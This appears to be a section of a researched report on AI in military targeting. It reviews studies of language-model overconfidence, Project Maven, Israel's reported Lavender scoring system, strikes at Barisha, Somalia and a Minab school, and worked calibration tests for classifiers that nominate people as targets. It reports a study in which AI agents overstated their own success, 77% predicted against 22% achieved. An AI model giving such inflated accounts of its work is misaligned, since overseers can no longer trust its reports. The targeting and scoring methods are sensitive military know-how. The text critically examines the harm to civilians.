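Longer texts seem to add errors of their own. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models on texts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (word fragments). With the longer texts, most models more often invented answers about people or things that the documents did not mention. The rate rose from 42% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 3% to 12% for GLM 4.5 Air. The equivalent error in a target file would be a confident paragraph about the phone of a brother who does not exist. The test did not record how confident the models said they were.

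The nearest parallel to Oskamp is a study of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their probability of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before starting, when the agents had less information, tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after reviewing the finished work. The differences were not always statistically significant, and judging one's own work is a different task from reading somebody else's file.

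Relevant evidence can greatly improve accuracy. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested how well models judged scientists' confidence in various claims. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro search online for evidence raised its accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%. Irrelevant material does not always inflate confidence. When *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to the ten a system had retrieved, accuracy and certainty both fell on two of three datasets and changed little on the third.

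The more consistent failure is that confidence falls too slowly when evidence is missing. In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026), removing the relevant text cut accuracy to 5% in one subset of questions, while confidence stayed at 52%. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a similar result for 500 medical questions. The human experiments differ a little, because extra facts pushed confidence up, but either failure would produce a target file with a high score and thin evidence.

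How models treat doubtful evidence is less settled. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discount exact repeats of a message, so they might avoid overcounting a tip that three agencies filed word for word. They are more likely to accept a wrong report if it names the answer they already found plausible, which resembles confirmation bias. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models' stated confidence did not differ significantly between reliable evidence and evidence that supported the answer only by coincidence.

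A model can also treat its own earlier conclusions as evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) finds that models became overconfident after seeing their own previous answer, even with no new information. They also lost too much confidence when another model contradicted them. A system that rereads its own assessment each morning could therefore become more confident in its suspicion of someone, though one firm objection might change its answer.

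Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later choose between standing by the answer and replying "I don't know". The rating predicted that choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When four models rated their confidence on a scale of labels, a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one only 53 to 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, at 62 to 80%, but a user who sees only the text of the answer cannot see them.

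People are overconfident too, so language models' confidence should be judged against theirs. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people were about as accurate as the more advanced language models but far less overconfident. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% on questions about data tables, the format of call records, and got 76.2% right. Those models are now old, but ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the true odds of being right. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that overconfidence was greatest on hard tests and that models were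 underconfident on the easiest. This is unhelpful for targeting, where the hard cases are the ones that need a second opinion.

### Scale, for worse and better

A model can make fewer mistakes per case than the people it replaces and still make many more in total, because it assesses more cases. A team that assesses 20 people a day and gets 10% of them wrong makes two errors, while software that assesses 1,000 a day and gets 5% wrong makes 50. The software's errors will also tend to resemble one another. Analysts may have different blind spots, but copies of a model share theirs, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* makes this point about agents that share a model, a tool or a set of documents.

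An ensemble, which averages several separately trained models, reduces errors that differ between its members. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that many studies have found significant improvements from ensembling. Lehmann and colleagues found only partial improvements, and for one model the ensemble made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. An ensemble cannot correct an inherited error. Five models trained on the same mislabelled reports will all classify the driver as a courier, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

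Better training methods address overconfidence more directly. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) penalises a model in training when it is more confident with one input than with all of them together, which reduced overconfidence on wrong answers. In *Confidence Falls Short* (2026), limiting the stronger input helped a classifier make better use of both sound and video. Du and colleagues trained a model on pairs of clean and noisy pictures so that its confidence would respond to the noise. More capable models can also help, since *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) finds notably better calibration in models that reason with images. These methods all need correct labels, which the civilian datasets mostly have.

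For the same reason, the civilian percentages do not carry over to targeting. Nobody knows whether a working military system loses 15% of its accuracy in an unfamiliar district or 70%. The tendency to stay confident on unfamiliar input probably does carry over, because it appears in models built for medicine, satellite images and text, and Simpson described it in a weapons-related program. The civilian tests may well be too easy, because people who are being hunted deliberately change their habits and swap phones, and the medical and satellite tests involve no such deception.

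Researchers can test machines on a scale that is impossible with people. Oskamp had 32 readers assess one patient, while Lehmann and colleagues ran 16 models on 15 damaged versions of their test pictures, for a total of more than two million classifications. Developers can also rerun the same case with one piece of evidence removed. An analyst who has read an informant's tip cannot forget it before looking at the video, but a model can assess the sacks and the motorbike with the tip in the file, then start fresh and assess them without it. If the score drops from 90% to 20%, the video was never a separate source. Developers can make this comparison without knowing whether the man was a courier, but they need to know that to tell which score was closer to the truth.

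## AI targeting systems in use

Outsiders know much less about deployed targeting systems than about the civilian models that researchers test. For years the US military has exempted Project Maven, its best-known AI programme, from freedom of information requests. Most of what the public knows about its workings comes from a 2026 book by Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who drew on hundreds of interviews. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) praises the book's neutrality but says that some sources may have given Manson a curated picture. Public knowledge of Israel's Lavender system comes mainly from anonymous officers. Official documents on individual strikes rarely mention software, so claims about AI's role in those strikes often rest on inference.

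### What Project Maven detects and fuses

Maven began in 2017 as a set of computer vision models, which find and label objects in images. The Pentagon trained them on drone footage and later on satellite pictures. The data company Palantir then built Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that displays the models' detections alongside many other kinds of intelligence.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform using Pentagon demonstrations, Manson's reporting and unpublished Palantir documents. A model finds a potential target in live video and draws a yellow box around it. The user selects the box, and the software ranks the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. *Maven's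 dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for Airwars, lists drones, radar, satellites and text among the feeds, and pattern-of-life analysis among the programme's purposes. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson adds signals intelligence and approved open-source material to the feeds.

Palantir later added language models, at first Anthropic's Claude, which summarise documents and answer questions. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. This is the closest these accounts come to describing automated pattern-of-life analysis, but Batir was describing a capability, and he did not say that anyone had used it to choose a person to attack.

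A box marked "vehicle" identifies an object but doesn't show whether the driver is a fighter. In the public demonstrations, people make that judgement and also confirm or reject the labels. When a display puts fused data side by side, an officer might count a detection, a phone location and an old site label as three sources for "enemy vehicle", even though the detection supports only "vehicle".

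Published accuracy figures vary widely. In Somalia, where the military first fielded the models in December 2017, more than half of their detections were wrong, according to Kraus. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) cites US officials who told Bloomberg that accuracy could fall below 30% in desert terrain. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. None of these figures separates false alarms, such as drawing a box around a rock, from misses, such as missing a truck, although the two kinds of error endanger different people.

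Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then ran the agency responsible for Maven's image models, said in a 2025 speech that the system could make 1,000 targeting recommendations in an hour. He also praised a 20-person Army team that had outdone the 2,000 people who chose urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people split 1,000 recommendations in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. Nobody has shown that a real team worked at that rate, but one officer told Manson that approving detections went "Accept. Accept. Accept."

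### Barisha, 26 October 2019

During the raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, US aircraft attacked a van near the Syrian village of Barisha. They killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. He told NPR that his friends had been driving him home from an olive press, where all three worked as farm labourers.

Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The claim about the software's role rests on Manson's reporting. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), which describes a redacted military report that NPR sued to obtain, does not mention Maven.

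According to the military's report, at 11.26 pm troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had just fought. It turned towards the compound and drove 165 metres with no warning. At 11.27 an aircraft fired across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van, and then hit it. At 15 miles an hour the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

The military counted his failure to stop as a sign of hostility. But almost any driver would have failed to stop in that time, so it was very weak evidence that he was a fighter rather than a labourer. A pilot also saw what he took for secondary explosions and inferred weapons on board. The report reached no conclusion about what had exploded, and an official withdrew by email an early claim that the van had fired on the helicopters. The report's analyst recommended an intelligence annex to support calling the men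 combatants, if such intelligence existed. Central Command found no record that anyone wrote one, and its investigators apparently never contacted Barakat.

The military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. Evidence for his account includes his testimony and receipts showing he had transported olives in the preceding days. Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst, considers the strike a misidentification.

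If Manson's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and people misjudged it in about a minute without any pattern-of-life analysis. The Barisha case is therefore weak evidence about false confidence from long surveillance. It does show a drawback of better detection that advocates seldom mention. A model that finds vehicles people have missed will also find more civilian ones, and whether each is attacked then depends on somebody's hurried judgement. The van was driving towards US troops, though, so they might have fired on it even without the software.

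### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. In November 2026 it compared the two years before Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after. Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, makes the comparison its headline. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures. The deaths per strike in this table are a simple division:

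| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier death rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is weak evidence that the underlying rate changed, because with so few strikes, a gap of roughly that size would arise by chance about three times in ten even if the rate had stayed the same.

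The US had also loosened its rules. The near-certainty standard applied to strikes in parts of Somalia until March 2017, when President Trump designated those areas an "area of active hostilities". Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that air strikes increased dramatically after the directive, which the government never published. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased strikes and civilian deaths without any software.

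The "before" period includes the nine months between the directive and Maven's arrival, so it mixes two sets of rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would hold the rules roughly constant. However, it would not account for the other changes, and the count would be based on even fewer strikes.

It is also uncertain when the AI began to matter. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They began using it only with a contractor's help, and then only sometimes. Some strikes in the "after" column may have involved no more AI than those in the "before" column.

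Shabibi acknowledges most of this. His article names the other factors and concludes that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" as long as the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. His narrower claim, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, is sound, but a modest reduction would not show up in the figures. Strikes under the looser rules might have killed more or fewer people without Maven.

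Official casualty figures can be wrong. The Intercept (2019) reports that US Africa Command initially said an April 2018 strike near El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, its first confirmed civilian casualties in Somalia.

### A death that nobody can attribute

A named official has connected Maven to one set of strikes. On the night of 2 February 2024, the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped identify where there might be threats. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) identifies him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres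 from a parked car when a missile hit it.

It is unclear whether AI was used in this strike. A Central Command spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among those Moore had described. At least one of these statements must be incomplete, and neither shows that AI chose the car. Al-Rawi was a bystander, so even a link to Maven would not show that the software had misidentified anything.

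The second statement matters more for judging these systems than for judging this death, because an army that does not record which detections contributed to which strikes cannot calculate how often the software is wrong or compare its accuracy with that of unaided analysts. Airwars reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to select targets.

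### Lavender

Lavender is much closer to SKYNET than Maven is, because it reportedly scored individuals. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The officers described a machine learning system that rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The ratings used surveillance data on behaviour such as changing phones often or sharing a messaging group with a known militant. At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

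About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the system's selections by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Commanders then authorised wide use of its lists. As reported, the 90% is a positive predictive value. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. The officers also said that the threshold for inclusion changed, and lowering it would normally increase the share of errors. No outsider has seen the sample or the criteria (the section on calibration tests covers what a valid check would need).

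Several of the reported errors are misassociations, in which the system marked people who shared a name and nickname with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. It also reportedly marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, whose communications resembled those of fighters. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run interior security ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If so, the model learned a disputed definition of membership, and staff who shared that definition would have counted those people as correct when checking its output.

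Human review was brief. One officer told The Guardian, according to The Independent, that he would spend 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that pace, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Abraham's sources said the check for junior militants was mainly meant to confirm that the target was male, since the armed wings did not enlist women. This would catch a phone that a fighter had passed to his wife, but not one he had passed to his brother.

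The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about terminology, since a database that fuses sources can also produce a score. The denial conflicts more directly with a talk given at Tel Aviv University in early 2023 by an officer who led AI work at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members who resembled known ones, though he was describing earlier fighting and said that people made the decisions.

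The officers and the military contradict each other on the speed and quality of review, and no log of decisions has been published that could settle the matter. The six officers had direct experience and described similar practices, so their accounts are considerably stronger evidence than a single leak. However, they were a small, self-selected group, and they mainly described the first weeks of the war. In the later Israeli experiment, military personnel trusted human intelligence more than machine intelligence, but this does not refute the officers' accounts because the participants were not working through hundreds of names under wartime orders.

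In August 2025, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The Israeli military disputed the figures. The figures suggest that about 17% of the dead were fighters whom Israeli intelligence could name, but they do not measure Lavender's error rate, because the dead also include bystanders and fighters whom intelligence staff never identified.

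### Minab, 28 February 2026

On the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. The building had once been part of a military site, and a US target database still listed it as a naval facility.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account of how the label went uncorrected. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls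 and a football pitch, according to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television report on Bloomberg's findings.

The error at Minab was in the site label. Nobody had inferred from the pattern of life at the school that the people there were sailors. Even brief observation of their movements would probably have exposed the mistake, since children arrive at a school in the morning and leave later in the day. The case is still relevant to data fusion because the target file correctly recorded what the place had been but omitted a newer report that another part of the same government already had.

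Estimates of the death toll differ, and there is no final count. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The UN fact-finding mission's figure is at least 156 according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), and 157 according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The figure of 156 fits AP's report that the mission counted at least 178 dead in two strikes, 22 of them in Lamerd. Bloomberg's investigation put the number of children killed at 123 or more, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

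In September 2026 the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes the finding as intentional targeting of a school building, but a crew that believed the building was a naval facility would also have aimed at it. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

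#### Human error or overreliance on AI

Critics blamed AI for the school strike within days, partly because the military had used Maven Smart System and Claude to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign who rejected this. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen long in advance by people who gather intelligence and study satellite pictures, and that reviewers should have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. By their account, AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets and had little to do with a fixed site on an old list.

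Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI as causes. According to CCTV's summary, some Central Command staff had expected Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying defects in it. Erfan also lists staffing cuts as a cause, so the newsletter's headline, which says the Pentagon blames AI, goes further than the newsletter's summary.

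The two accounts are compatible on the most important point. People created the label and failed to correct it, and other people may then have trusted software to catch the error. Their mistake would resemble the one behind the 2015 strike in Pakistan, where observers treated not seeing hostages as evidence that there were none. Suppose 5% of the entries on a target list are out of date. If software flags four out of five of these entries, and no others, an unflagged entry has about a 1% chance of being out of date. If the software does not check for outdated entries, the chance is still 5%. An officer who wrongly assumed that the software made this check would expect about 10 outdated entries among 1,000 unflagged sites, when there would be about 50.

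The accounts conflict over how the school came to be on that day's list. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, while Albergotti's sources say people had selected it beforehand. Both could be true if the software ranked sites already on the list. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. Even if he is right, that leaves open how much that person relied on the screen.

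Bloomberg's version deserves somewhat more weight because its sources included officials involved in the internal review, while Albergotti's sources spoke less than three weeks after the strike. All the sources are anonymous, though, and everyone concerned has a reason to shift responsibility. Staff may prefer to blame the software, and Palantir and its supporters the data.

In July 2026, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the strike on a school in Minab, Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. As of 23 October,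 the report had been nearly finished for months but remained unpublished, and the administration had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

### The case for these systems

Advocates first argue that these systems save analysts time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. If software assembles the data, analysts could use the time saved to look for civilians, check who owns a phone or ask a second source.

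Militaries can also use those hours to carry out more strikes. CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System. It concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no measurement of errors. With ten times as many strikes, the error rate would have to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same.

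The humanitarian argument for AI targeting is that a model can detect people whom a tired observer misses. During one US raid, an algorithm detected somebody hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Roughly half of US-caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan did not involve misidentification, and many of these were people the attackers never expected to be there. A model that counts people near a building and raises an alarm before the launch would directly address that problem.

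One member of the Maven team applied this argument to the 2021 Kabul strike, in which Maven played no part. "Those ten Afghan civilians would have been alive," he wrote on LinkedIn, if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. He may be right about the last two minutes, when a child was visible in the footage and the crew's expectation of a car bomb would not have influenced a detector. But the strike cell had spent eight hours following the wrong Corolla, and a model that correctly labelled the car, the driver and the containers would not have contradicted the analysts' theory. A late alarm would have stopped the strike only if the strike cell had acted on it, and in Uruzgan the crew softened a correct report of children.

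Another Maven veteran argued that algorithms are more consistent than people. He had witnessed a friendly fire incident in 2011 and told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Software does not get tired or frightened, and it can apply the same test at any hour. But it repeats its mistakes just as reliably, and deployed models change. Manson describes how, in 2022, the Americans helping Ukraine had companies retrain the algorithms overnight because they performed badly on tanks and snow. Retraining may well have improved them, but it also means that an accuracy figure from one month may not describe the model in use the next. The veteran also claimed that the machine "can't be worse than a human", which does not fit the tests in which Maven scored 60% and analysts 84%.

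Albergotti compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, which have fatal accidents but, in his view, fewer than human drivers do. That claim can be tested, because anyone can count crashes and miles, and police usually establish who was in each car. Settling the debate over AI-assisted strikes would take similar evidence, but the US publishes neither the number of attacks that used the software nor a reliable account of who died in them. Palantir's spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figure for lives saved.

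According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to compare each site on a target list with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. This proposal is narrower than the others and the most convincing. It might well have worked at Minab, since even Iranian business listings included the school. The check does not require a model to judge anyone's behaviour or status, and testers could measure how well it works by adding known schools and clinics to a practice list. It would also need a commander willing to remove a target after a warning. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence. The 2019 note shows that the US already had the warning it needed.

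## Calibration tests for target classifiers

To test a classifier's confidence, an army needs to know what score each nominated person received and who that person really was. (A nomination is a person or site that software or an analyst proposes as a possible target.) Storing the scores is easy, but finding out who the people were is much harder. An invented case in which their identities are already known shows what the tests measure.

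### One thousand scored nominations

Suppose a classifier nominates 1,000 people as couriers in a year, and investigators later establish the truth about all of them. To keep the arithmetic short, the classifier gives only five different scores:

| Score | People nominated | Actual couriers | Share who were couriers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 0 points |
| 65% | 150 | 96 | 64% | 1 point |
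| 75% | 200 | 144 | 72% | 3 points |
| 85% | 250 | 205 | 82% | 3 points |
| 95% | 300 | 270 | 90% | 5 points |

A reliability diagram plots the score on the horizontal axis and the share of people with that score who were couriers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated classifier's points would lie on the diagonal. Here the point for 55% lies on the diagonal and the other four lie below it, which means the classifier is overconfident.

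Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, weighted by the number of people at each score:

(100 × 0 + 150 × 1 + 200 × 3 + 250 × 3 + 300 × 5) / 1,000 = 3 points

Three points sounds small. But a commander who trusted the 95% scores would expect 15 mistakes among those 300 people, and there were 30.

ECE also does not measure whether a classifier can distinguish couriers from other people. Of the 1,000 people, 770 were couriers, so a classifier that gave everybody a score of 77% would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score does penalise such a classifier. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a courier and 0 for anyone else, so lower is better. A courier with a score of 95% adds 0.0025 to the total, and a civilian with the same score adds 0.9025.

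The Brier score for the 1,000 nominations is 0.165. Giving everybody a score of 77% would produce 0.177, so the classifier predicts who is a courier only slightly better than a constant would. The Brier score is not very sensitive to overconfidence, and would improve only to 0.164 if the scores in the table matched the observed rates exactly. Either summary figure can look acceptable while the scores that lead to strikes are wrong twice as often as they should be, so anyone deciding on strikes should look at the 95% row itself.

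### A bad group inside a good average

Suppose a classifier gives 300 people a 95% score for being couriers. Thirty of them are drivers, journalists or aid workers, and only six of those 30 are couriers. Of the other 270 people, 264 are couriers. The classifier is slightly underconfident for this larger group, since 98% of its classifications there are correct. It is correct for only 20% of the drivers, journalists and aid workers, who account for 24 of its 30 mistakes at that score.

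The reliability diagram doesn't show this because it plots all 300 people as one point. Calculating the gaps separately for the two groups raises the ECE only from 3 points to 4.5, because 30 people are a small part of 1,000. A tester therefore has to report the group of 30 separately. Thirty cases are enough to expose an error this large, since the 95% confidence interval for the share of couriers runs from about 8% to 39%, far below the stated probability of 95%.

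Testing calibration within an occupational group, such as lorry drivers, requires a record of what each person did for a living. A classifier that only sorts people into "courier" and "not courier" does not need that information, so testers would have to collect it separately. They also have to think of the group beforehand. No method can check every possible group, and smaller groups provide fewer cases to judge by.

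### Correcting the scores

Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017 for overconfident neural networks, adjusts all of a classifier's scores with one number, the temperature T. The tester converts each score to odds, takes the logarithm, divides it by T and converts the result back to a probability. A T above 1 pulls the scores towards 50%. In the invented set, a T of 1.2 turns 95% into 92% and 85% into 81%, and the ECE falls from 3 points to about 1.3.

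This takes little effort and needs only a modest number of cases with known answers. But it doesn't change the order of the nominations, so the classifier gets no better at telling people apart. The 30 drivers, journalists and aid workers now have scores of 92%, although 80% of them are innocent.

Temperature scaling also assumes that future cases resemble the ones the tester used to choose T. Suppose the army moves the classifier to a district where the odds of anyone being a courier are a tenth as high. If the signals are just as informative there, a score of 92% should become about 53%. The software can't detect the change and will still display 92%.

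The method also needs a settled answer for every case. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses cases where the people who label the data disagree. If six of ten analysts call a man a fighter and four do not, the usual practice is to record "fighter" and discard the disagreement. Keeping the 60% would preserve a useful warning, but it would measure how divided the analysts were rather than the chance that he is a fighter, since all ten might have read the same false tip.

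### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain, giving no answer when its score falls below a set level. If the one in the example abstained below 90%, it would answer for 300 people and get 30 wrong. Its error rate would fall from 23% to 10%, but somebody else would have to assess the other 700 people.

Abstaining works if the classifier assigns low confidence to its wrong answers. It misclassified the 24 innocent drivers, journalists and aid workers with high confidence, so they make up about a tenth of its mistakes before it abstains and four-fifths afterwards. Developers can add a second rule that abstains when the input looks unlike the training data. That might have helped the Air Force program that reported 90% confidence on data from an unfamiliar sensor. It would probably not help an aid worker whose travel closely resembles the training data.

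If the software abstains on uncertain cases and passes them to analysts who have already read the informant's tip, the analysts may settle each one in favour of the tip.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns scores into sets of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. Suppose testers know the true status of 199 people. They rank these people from best to worst by the score the classifier gave to each person's correct label, and set a cut-off at the 190th score. For a new person, the software keeps every label whose score is at least as good as the cut-off. The result may be "courier", "not courier", both, or occasionally neither. A result of "both" is a form of abstention.

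The guarantee holds if the new person comes from the same pool as the 199, because he is then equally likely to land in any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. He has a 95% chance of landing in the first 190, in which case the set includes his true label. This is true for any classifier, however badly calibrated, and for any distribution of the data.

More cases allow a stronger guarantee. With the seven known couriers in the SKYNET test, the best possible guarantee for couriers would be 87.5%.

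The guarantee covers the error rate across everyone the system assesses, not among the people it flags. In a district of 10,000 adults with 100 couriers, a 95% guarantee allows 500 wrong results. If all 500 were civilians whom the software labelled only "courier", and it also found all 100 couriers, five in six people flagged would be civilians. A separate 95% guarantee for civilians barely helps, since it still allows 495 mistakes among the 9,900.

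The symmetry fails when the new person comes from a different pool. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate language models, notes that a shift between the calibration data and the test data voids guarantees of this type. An adversary can cause such a shift on purpose. If couriers learn that swapping SIM cards attracts attention, they can stop doing it, or pass their old phones to people unconnected to them.

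### Research on calibration under shift

Developers have had some success in keeping models calibrated when the data changes. The method in *Binary Agreement* reduced the average calibration error of language models from 14 points to 8 when the test questions were in different languages from the calibration questions. One variant, which relies on the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, did well on familiar questions. But on every kind of shift it had a larger average error than a variant that learns its first stage from data, and when the type of mathematics problem changed, it did worse than the models' uncorrected probabilities. A buyer who compared the two variants only on familiar data could easily have chosen the one that does worse when the data changes.

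*CALIBER* (2026) trains a language model to estimate its chance of being right both before and after it reasons. After training on mathematics, the model gave more reliable probabilities on other kinds of questions than models trained to give a single estimate, but the paper describes calibration on unfamiliar data as still challenging. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) tests its method on photographs with increasing levels of artificial damage and reports a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than most rival methods at every level.

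Some calibration methods need no examples from the new setting, which suits an army arriving somewhere for the first time. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) proposes one for image models and warns that better confidence estimates are not "a complete solution to model reliability". *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) deals with covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer stays the same. That might describe a district with more lorry drivers, but it would not describe one where couriers have started to take the bus, because taking the bus now implies something different about a person.

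These papers give good reason to think that developers can reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar data, but none shows that an army could tell whether it had succeeded. The researchers had correct answers for the new data, so they could measure the remaining error, and they faced no opponent trying to defeat the method. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* describes the subject as "still largely under-studied", even for ordinary pictures.

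### Nominations with no reliable answer

Every method so far requires someone to know who the nominated people were, but the people who check nominations often use the same intelligence that produced them.

Suppose reviewers confirm 90 of 100 nominations, the same rate Israeli intelligence staff reportedly found in a larger check of Lavender's selections. If a fifth of those confirmations are wrong, only 72 nominations are correct. A classifier that scored all 100 at 90% would look perfectly calibrated but would be overconfident by 18 points. If the reviewers may also have wrongly rejected some of the other ten, the number of correct nominations could be anywhere from 72 to 82. The review results don't show these errors, so someone has to recheck a sample of the confirmations by a different method.

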